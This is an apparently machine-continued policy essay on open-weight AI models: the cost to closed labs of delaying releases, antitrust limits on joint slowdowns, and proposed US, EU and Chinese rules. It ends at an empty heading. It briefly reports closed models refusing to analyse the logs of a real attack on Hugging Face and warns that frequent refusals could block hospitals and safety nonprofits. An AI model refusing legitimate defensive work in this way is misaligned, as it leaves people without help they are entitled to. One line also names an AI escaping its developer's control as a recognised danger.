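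Modular training might be a more precise method. Broadly, the developer trains a model so that a dangerous kind of knowledge collects in a separate part, then leaves that part out of the public version. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls research of this kind by Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio promising. The method could avoid the main drawback of filtering, which is that data useful to attackers often teaches ordinary programming too. But someone with suitable data could try to teach the model the missing skill. Modular training would therefore help most where such data is scarce or retraining is expensive.

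Özcan and colleagues propose testing each model to decide how openly to release it. A developer could release a model in full if there is credible evidence that it is safe, and give only vetted users access to a riskier one. This would not restrict most small models. It would be hardest to apply to a flagship model that is both very useful and good at hacking, because both often come from the same skill.

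### Whether open weights help defenders

The signatories of the July letter argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. Open weights let many teams do this work. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Many of the companies that signed sell hardware or services for open-weight models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

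The strict safeguards on closed models give some support to the argument that defenders need open-weight models. A hospital that wants to test its own network asks for much the same things as a criminal who wants to break into it. If Claude refuses so often that a safety nonprofit can't finish a benchmark, it may refuse the hospital too. An approved-access programme can solve this for large organisations, but a small one may never get in. Moonshot makes the related point that owners of older, neglected systems could use an open-weight model to inspect them.

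Another advantage of open weights is privacy, because a company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send its source code or a list of its unpatched flaws to an outside provider. AISI also notes that nobody else can change or withdraw an open-weight model that a defender depends on, and that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

But attackers get the model on the same day, and their job is often smaller because they need only one way in. A defender has to check every system, install the patches and make sure nothing stops working. A server costs each of them $6,720 a week, but most of the defender's expense comes after the model has found the flaw. A small organisation with no security staff may not be able to use the findings at all.

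The case for open access is weakest in biology. In his July statement, Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies can often fix a flaw in days, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Amodei says testing before release should settle whether the worry is justified, but tests of hacking ability can't do that.

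Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, so defenders with access to the closed ones already have some months to prepare for hacking attacks. Open-weight developers can also give defenders a smaller head start. For example, Z.ai warned affected organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, according to Ding and Anderson.

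## The commercial cost of holding back

Commercial hosts sell access to open-weight models to people who could not run them on their own hardware, so a closed lab that holds back a model may lose customers to those hosts. In the earlier example of two labs and an outsider, k was the amount a lab loses to the outsider by slowing down. For a company with shareholders, these lost sales are a large part of k.

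### Closed labs and an open-weight fringe

Economists describe a market like this as a dominant group facing a competitive fringe. The group is large enough to choose its price. The fringe consists of many small sellers who accept that price and sell as much as they profitably can. Here the group is the closed labs, if they act together, and the fringe is the hosts of open-weight models. At any price p, the labs can sell only what the hosts don't:

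labs' demand(p) = market demand(p) − hosts' supply(p)

Suppose that at a price of p per unit, customers want 100 − p units a month and hosts supply p units, where a unit is a fixed amount of useful work. The labs can then sell the remaining 100 − 2p units. If a unit costs them 10 to produce, their profit is (p − 10)(100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of 30.

Now the labs jointly delay their next models while open-weight models keep improving. Each month, hosts can supply 4 more units of useful work at any given price than the month before. After three months, the labs' demand has fallen to 88 − 2p and their best price has fallen to 27.

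| | Price | Labs' sales | Hosts' sales | Labs' monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight models | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 |
| Before the delay | 30 | 40 | 30 | 800 |
| Three months into the delay | 27 | 34 | 39 | 578 |

The labs' sales have fallen by 15 per cent, and their profit has fallen further, by 28 per cent, because they have also had to cut the price. If releasing on time would have kept their profit at 800 a month, a three-month delay costs them 452 in total and a six-month delay costs 1,498. Doubling the delay more than triples the cost because the losses are largest in the later months.

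Delaying together still costs each lab less than delaying alone, because the lab doesn't lose customers to closed rivals. But it can still lose them to companies that host open-weight models, since those companies aren't part of the agreement.

The example has one product and one price, while real customers use AI for both easy and hard work. If no open-weight model can do a task, hosts can't sell it, and a delay costs the labs only the extra sales a new model would have brought. The cost of a delay depends on how much of the labs' revenue comes from work that open-weight models can do or soon will.

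### Evidence that customers switch

Much of the evidence comes from the model marketplace OpenRouter. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese labs' share of tokens from the nine largest vendors rose from 15 to 52 per cent in the year to April 2026. Total volume grew elevenfold over the same period, so the other vendors' tokens grew about sixfold. Much of the Chinese growth was therefore new use rather than use taken from American models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, separates substitution from market expansion and also examines customers who use several models at once.

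The shift continued into the summer. An article carried by Hindustan Times in July reports that OpenRouter's customers used the top American and Chinese labs about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would have given the Chinese labs about 64 per cent of the two groups' combined tokens. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that by mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight.

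Usage is also high on hosts outside OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison uses a summer figure for Fireworks and a spring one for OpenAI, and it leaves out ChatGPT, but Fireworks' volume still shows that hosting open-weight models has become a large business.

Price is an obvious reason to switch. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its tests at $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable, according to Hindustan Times. These figures reflect both the price per token and how many tokens each model uses. Fable cost almost 70 times as much as DeepSeek's model but less than three times as much as Kimi K3. A customer who wants something close to Fable's quality therefore saves less than one who can accept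 a weaker model.

Axios reports that most corporate AI work, such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions, doesn't need the best model available. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries.

Some customers also want protection against losing access. When the US government's intervention made Fable unavailable for three weeks, many companies began testing open-weight alternatives they could get from several hosts or run themselves. Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than delaying a new one, because customers can keep using their current model during a delay. The episode is therefore better evidence of what sudden government orders cost a lab than of what a planned delay would cost.

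### Tokens and revenue

Closed providers received about 96 per cent of spending on models through OpenRouter in mid-2025. Revenue share can differ greatly from token share because token prices vary widely. In the data behind *Demand for LLMs*, the price of a million output tokens ranged from zero to $600.

If closed models have a share t of all tokens, and their tokens cost k times as much as open-weight ones, their share of spending is tk / (tk + 1 − t). The table applies this formula to CodeSOTA's figures and counts every non-Chinese vendor as a closed lab, which is only roughly true.

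| Price of a closed token relative to an open one | Closed share of spending, with 85% of tokens | Closed share of spending, with 48% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 96% | 79% |
| 10 times | 98% | 90% |
| 30 times | 99% | 97% |

CodeSOTA says premium vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. At those ratios, closed labs could have lost their majority of tokens and still received at least 90 per cent of spending. But their 96 per cent share of spending in mid-2025 fits a ratio of only four, which would put their share at about 79 per cent by April 2026. The 96 per cent figure is too old to show closed labs' current share of the market.

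Low prices alone don't seem to win customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people use it. Customers made heavy use of expensive closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as low-priced open-weight models. The study concludes that customers use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for cheaper work in bulk.

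OpenRouter is also a very small part of the market. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its annualised revenue in July at $140 million. OpenRouter keeps about 5 per cent of what customers spend, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, so customers were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. All spending through OpenRouter, including on Claude, equals about 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

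OpenRouter's users aren't typical either. In April 2025, one of the larger applications on the site was Chub AI, a service for role-play with invented characters. Developers who choose OpenRouter usually want to compare models or switch between them easily, while a bank with a direct contract for Claude doesn't appear in the data. The data therefore probably overstates how readily most customers switch. But it also omits companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware, so it could understate total open-weight use.

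The closed labs' revenue is the best evidence that they have kept their most valuable customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $65 billion in the same months that Chinese models took over OpenRouter's rankings. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of AI start-ups' revenue was 89 per cent and rising, according to a headline on the page of The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. That figure leaves out Google, which isn't a start-up, and growth in a booming market doesn't show how much more the labs would have earned without open-weight competition.

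Closed labs could survive even if the investor's forecast is right. If the 5 per cent of queries left to them cost 20 times as much each as the rest, those queries would account for about half of all spending. A delay becomes expensive for the labs when open-weight models start to handle that 5 per cent too.

### What delays have cost so far

In its longest known delay, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, but he doesn't give amounts. The company continued to sell its other models during the delay, and its revenue passed $65 billion soon afterwards. The delay didn't stop Anthropic's growth, though the company might have grown faster with an earlier release.

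The six-week delay in pretraining can't have cost Anthropic any sales yet, because a model that starts training in January won't go on sale until later in 2027. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads the next closed lab by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead.

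If Anthropic's revenue is $65 billion a year and would grow by 5 per cent a month, delaying all of that growth by 42 days would leave revenue about 6.5 per cent lower than planned, or $4.2 billion a year. This rough estimate is probably too high, because some growth comes from selling existing models to more customers, and chips meant for the training run can do other work in the meantime. But it would be too low if customers left for a closed rival and stayed there.

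Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't indicate how large a loss Anthropic expects.

Investors didn't seem worried by the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening on 30 November, after Amodei announced it. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) puts the gain for the whole day at 15.86 per cent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives a market value of around $1.3 trillion, so the shares gained roughly $200 billion, or three years' revenue at the summer rate. A six-week delay could hardly be worth that much to shareholders,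 so other causes must explain most of the rise.

There were several:

- MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.
- Several banks had just begun to cover the company and recommended buying.
- The price had recently fallen below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold the shares, which attracted bargain hunters.
- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

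The rise had also begun before the essay came out. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports a gain of about 11 per cent on the previous Friday. The delay also wasn't entirely news, since the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

The shares were so volatile that a modest reaction to the delay would have been impossible to detect. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that the price moved between about $74 and $123 in little more than a week. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) says that investors are still working out how to value the company. The price shows at most that investors didn't consider the delay a disaster.

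### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Anthropic made these decisions alone, so they raise no question of collusion. An agreement among rivals would raise one. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of them, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning a plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm to competition. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

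A coordinated pause could be illegal per se, according to Lawfare, because a court may decide that rivals who jointly hold back new products are restricting output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes serious antitrust problems. Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, would only partly protect the companies.

Safety is a difficult defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The labs could argue instead that a limit on speed is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project, such as common safety standards, in which case a court might apply the rule of reason. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) discusses this defence and a European precedent. In 2021, the European Commission fined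 Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing to limit how far they would develop a technology. They had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and had not fixed prices.

Customers have already sued over the slowdown, as Scripps News reported on 21 September in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, four subscribers claim that the companies began coordinating in July and that the agreement would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that AI development should slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging it among themselves.

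The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement exists. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits, which suggests that they hadn't yet agreed on any. But Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of his plan within hours, and the plaintiffs could cite that as a sign of coordination.

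The US government has shown little sympathy for an exemption. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. A narrower exemption might be easier to obtain. Lawfare warns that even the fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating on safety, and suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. That would help labs exchange safety findings, but it probably wouldn't let them agree on when to train.

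A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier company would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't colluding. This is a strong argument for putting Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days into law instead of leaving it to a deal among the labs.

Competition from open-weight models would help the labs in a case under the rule of reason. In the earlier example, at a price of 30, a 1 per cent price rise across the market would reduce total sales by 0.43 per cent but the labs' own sales by 1.5 per cent, because customers can go to the hosts. The Mercatus Center, which favours market-oriented policy, argues that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Labs have less power to do any of these things if their customers can easily leave.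 But a court applying the per se rule wouldn't consider this power.

A plaintiff could also use open-weight competition against the labs. The plaintiff might limit the case to the market for frontier models, where no host of open-weight models sells anything as good. And labs that slow down together while asking for rules that burden outsiders may seem to be protecting their position. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs. It adds that open-weight developers would have to pay for all the internal auditors and committees that the large labs already have.

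The legal case for an agreement is therefore weakest when open-weight models are far behind, which is also when the safety case is strongest. A joint slowdown then keeps dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, but customers have no close substitute to switch to. If open-weight models are close behind, customers are better protected because they can switch, but the slowdown does less to prevent misuse than its supporters hope.

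### Making every public model open-weight

Jake Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, wants to slow the race in nearly the opposite way. In *An open letter to Dario*, published the same day as Amodei's September essay, Gold (2026) asked Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model. The law would exempt internal and research models, and governments could still get access to unreleased ones.

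Gold believes every other kind of regulation would end up protecting the largest labs. These labs would help write the rules because few others understand the technology, and they could afford the lawyers and compliance staff that smaller competitors couldn't. He thinks Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, can legally put its mission ahead of short-term profit and so could back a law that would hurt its sales.

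The law would slow the race by making a lead less profitable. Hosts could sell a lab's newest model within days, so the lab would have little time to recover its training costs. In the earlier example, if hosts could supply any amount at a cost of 10 per unit, the price would fall to 10 and the labs' monthly profit of 800 would disappear. Investors would have less reason to pay for the next model, and a lab would lose less by waiting.

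*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) sets out this trade-off more formally. For each unit of product revenue, a fully closed developer earns a share δ and pays an operating cost c. A fully open developer earns no share and pays no operating cost but gains a reputational benefit ε. Openness therefore reduces the developer's return if ε is less than δ − c. With made-up values of 0.6 for δ, 0.2 for c and 0.1 for ε, the return falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

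Licence terms could weaken the effect. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats a developer's fee separately from its model's openness. If labs could publish their weights and still charge every commercial host a fee, they would keep part of their revenue and of their reason to race. For Gold's law to work as he intends, it would have to limit such fees.

His economic argument gets some unexpected support from OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who, according to Park (2026) in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*, has argued that open-weight models slow investment in AI infrastructure. Park doesn't cite a source for this, so it's weak evidence of OpenAI's view.

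The most serious objection to Gold's law is that it would give everyone the best public models at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* acknowledges that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but warns that they remove the gatekeeping that keeps criminals out. A heading in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This." The law would reduce the lag for public models to zero, so defenders would lose their head start. Authoritarian governments would get the same weights, and Willison (2026) notes that Amodei worries about such governments building stronger models than American ones.

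Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in August. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks whether regulation protects large companies or restrains them depends on what the rules require. He says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies in particular. Tech Trenches replies that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for testing and evaluators, while a smaller lab approaching the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. Exempting smaller labs solves this problem only until they get close to the frontier.

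Even if selling models became less profitable, there would still be other reasons to build them. Axios reports that Nvidia is expanding its family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips. Moonshot and other Chinese developers already publish their best models and keep training new ones. Governments that want AI for military use would also keep building models.

Gold's law exempts internal models, which leaves a large gap, although he says there is nothing in it "to game or dodge". A lab could keep its best model private, use it to develop the next one and sell only weaker models to the public. The more AI speeds up research, the more valuable this would become. Gold's law would encourage this internal use, whereas Amodei's proposed waiting period would at least delay it.

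## Rules that could reach open-weight developers and hosts

Gold's law would force companies to publish weights. Most rules governments were considering in December 2026 would instead either require developers to test a model before publishing it or limit who may use it afterwards. The argument over these rules became public in July, after reports that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

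### Where the companies stand

The July letter against premature restrictions began with 25 signatories. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the following weekend. In the text Microsoft published, the signatories also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They want lawmakers to treat distillation as an ordinary technique and to adopt narrow rules against unlawful extraction from closed models.

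Anthropic did not sign the letter. In his July statement for the company, Amodei said it had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also thought a ban on business use would mainly restrict legitimate American companies, not the criminals and foreign armies that worried him. He asked instead for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

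OpenAI's position is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but show the need for a national framework, which the company did not describe in detail. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require models to pass tests before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). That request is compatible with the letter, which opposes only "premature" restrictions.

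David Sacks and other critics see this as regulatory capture, since closed labs gain when rules make it harder for competitors to publish. Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The other side has commercial interests too. The signatories' best evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face. Closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so the company used open models on its own machines. This is only one case, but the company was defending itself in a real emergency.

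### Tests before release

The two sides are closer on testing than on anything else. Evaluators test a finished model for dangerous hacking or biological abilities, and the results determine whether the developer may release it. Amodei noted that recent industry proposals would apply such tests to the most capable models, regardless of country or openness, and exempt weaker ones.

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

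The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 10 November, would make the review compulsory. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. That risk is tolerable for a closed model, because the developer could still change it once the NSA finished its review, but the developer of an open-weight model could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

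Three other bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a further draft that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

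Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future, with more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This standard suits closed models, which a court can halt as evidence accumulates, but it works poorly for open-weight models, because a court can usefully act only before anyone has seen how people use them.

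The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The developer of an open-weight model could obey by switching off its own servers, but copies run by other hosts would keep running.

All these bills were pending in early December. Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for frontier safety rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government.

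None of these rules could stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. They would bind American open-weight developers, which are already further behind the frontier. If a 60-day review had delayed Amazon's Ergo by the full 60 days, the model would have been 235 days behind the frontier at release instead of 175. The US government could require a test before American companies host a foreign model, but by then anyone could have downloaded it.

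Under the graduated approach of Özcan and colleagues, a developer could widen access to a model in stages as evidence from testing supported it, instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. Giving the weights to vetted users is the vulnerable stage, because a leak by any one of them would effectively publish the model. Özcan and colleagues also found no common standard for these decisions, so one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

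### The EU's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act already binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere or publishes the model for free. A developer that uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information is exempt from some duties, mainly preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

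This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, though the last duty makes little sense once the weights are public.

In July 2025, the EU completed a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It therefore encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code.

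The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They are a serious threat to Mistral or Amazon but a weak one to a developer with no business in Europe. The Commission can also order a model off the market, which would end official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

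The rules mostly don't apply to people who alter a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model takes a few thousand dollars of computing, which would be far below that threshold.

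### Beijing's draft controls

Most flagship open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government has more influence over new releases than the US government or the EU. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping said that countries must encourage "open source and openness", which some observers took as an endorsement of open-weight releases regardless of the risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next spoke of the need to "ensure security and controllability", and argues that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

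On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that meets any of three criteria:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
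- It ranks in the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule for models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A model trained mostly on public text would be treated quite differently under the two accounts.

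Either way, the draft falls well short of a ban on open release. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and APIs, because the ministry does not count that as exporting the technology. But even with easy licensing, the government would learn of a release in advance and have a chance to refuse it. ChinaTalk also notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rule arrives.

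A temporary registration system took effect on the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot still published the weights of a flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The consultation ran until 15 November, and registration remains compulsory until the revised list takes effect (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

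The draft would also prohibit exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson connect this proposed ban to the decisions by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot to publish less or to reduce their models' hacking skills. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level that could do real harm. Alibaba may also have withheld its flagship model's weights for commercial reasons, since a company that sells access earns more when nobody else can host the model. Even so, these decisions are the clearest signs so far that a government can influence what open-weight developers publish.

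ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Such a run would take about 14 million chip-hours and cost about $28 million, on the earlier assumption that an H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour. The table compares such a run with the thresholds in four of the rules. The thresholds for the AI Kill Switch Act come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

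| Rule | Threshold | Largest Chinese models so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Covered, at about twice the threshold |
| China's draft | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | Covered by size or rank, but not by operations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of training compute, and $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Probably not covered |
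| Anthropic's framework | A very large model, and over $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research spending a year | Depends on the company's finances |

A revenue test also works poorly for open-weight developers because when other companies host a model, much of the money goes to them. The developer can therefore have a large effect on the world with modest sales. Read literally, the Kill Switch Act's test would also exempt any system in its first year on the market.

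### Bans on using Chinese models

Governments can also restrict the people who use a model. In October, DHS barred DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would extend the ban to every Chinese open-weight model on government devices and to software that relies on such a model.

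The joint House report published in November goes further. It recommends prohibiting Chinese models in federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Ordinary businesses could still use them, but the Trump administration has considered requiring disclosure. A company such as Airbnb would have to state on its website that it uses a Chinese model. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the aim as discouraging use without new restrictions, and says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

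These rules are hard to enforce because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The House report compares Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace. That equipment is easier to find because it is physical, such as a radio on a mast. A ban would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2 presumably counts, since it is built on Kimi K2.5. An American model trained partly on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning would be much harder to classify.

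Political pressure can affect which models companies use even without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The main effect on an agreement to slow down would be commercial. If American companies stopped using Kimi, closed labs would lose fewer customers while they waited, and k, the loss from slowing down when an outsider does not, would fall. Misuse would hardly change, as Amodei argues, and the labs would appear to benefit from protectionism. The House report also recommends a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. That would put more of the leading open-weight developers within reach of American law, but it could also shorten the lag between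 closed and open-weight models that makes a delay useful.

### Duties on hosts and repositories

A law could require commercial hosts to screen requests and ban customers, which they can do much as closed labs can. It could also require Hugging Face and similar repositories to withhold a large model until its developer showed test results. Based on how their sponsors and the press have presented them, the bills described above focus on developers and users and largely omit such requirements for hosts and repositories.

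The closest existing duty is in the chip rule of November 2026, which requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule's licensing threshold is roughly 750 chips. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips to run about 23 copies without reaching that threshold. The rule is meant to stop large training runs, and it doesn't apply to an American host that serves a Chinese model to Americans.

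Duties on hosts would fail mainly with customers who rent bare machines. A cloud company that rents out eight Nvidia B300 chips normally doesn't see which model the customer loads, and finding out would mean inspecting the customer's private work. The company could more easily check who the customer is and report unusually large rentals.

Repositories could recognise a forbidden model by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and people can share files without a repository. Repositories would do much more good by checking models before they are first published than by searching for copies afterwards.

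### Chips and distillation

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks even after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint.

The November rule is already in force. Congress may add to it, because lawmakers from both parties want stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The lawmakers' campaign gained support from allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China.

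Action on distillation has been slower. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models, according to *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, a PixelMind AI news digest that gives little detail. The government could also restrict exports to a developer by adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Z.ai was already on the list, but that by mid-October the government had not listed anyone over distillation.

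Sanctions for distillation would require good evidence of how a developer trained its model, and the evidence against Kimi K3 was thin. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict models that developers had built independently.

### What a treaty could check

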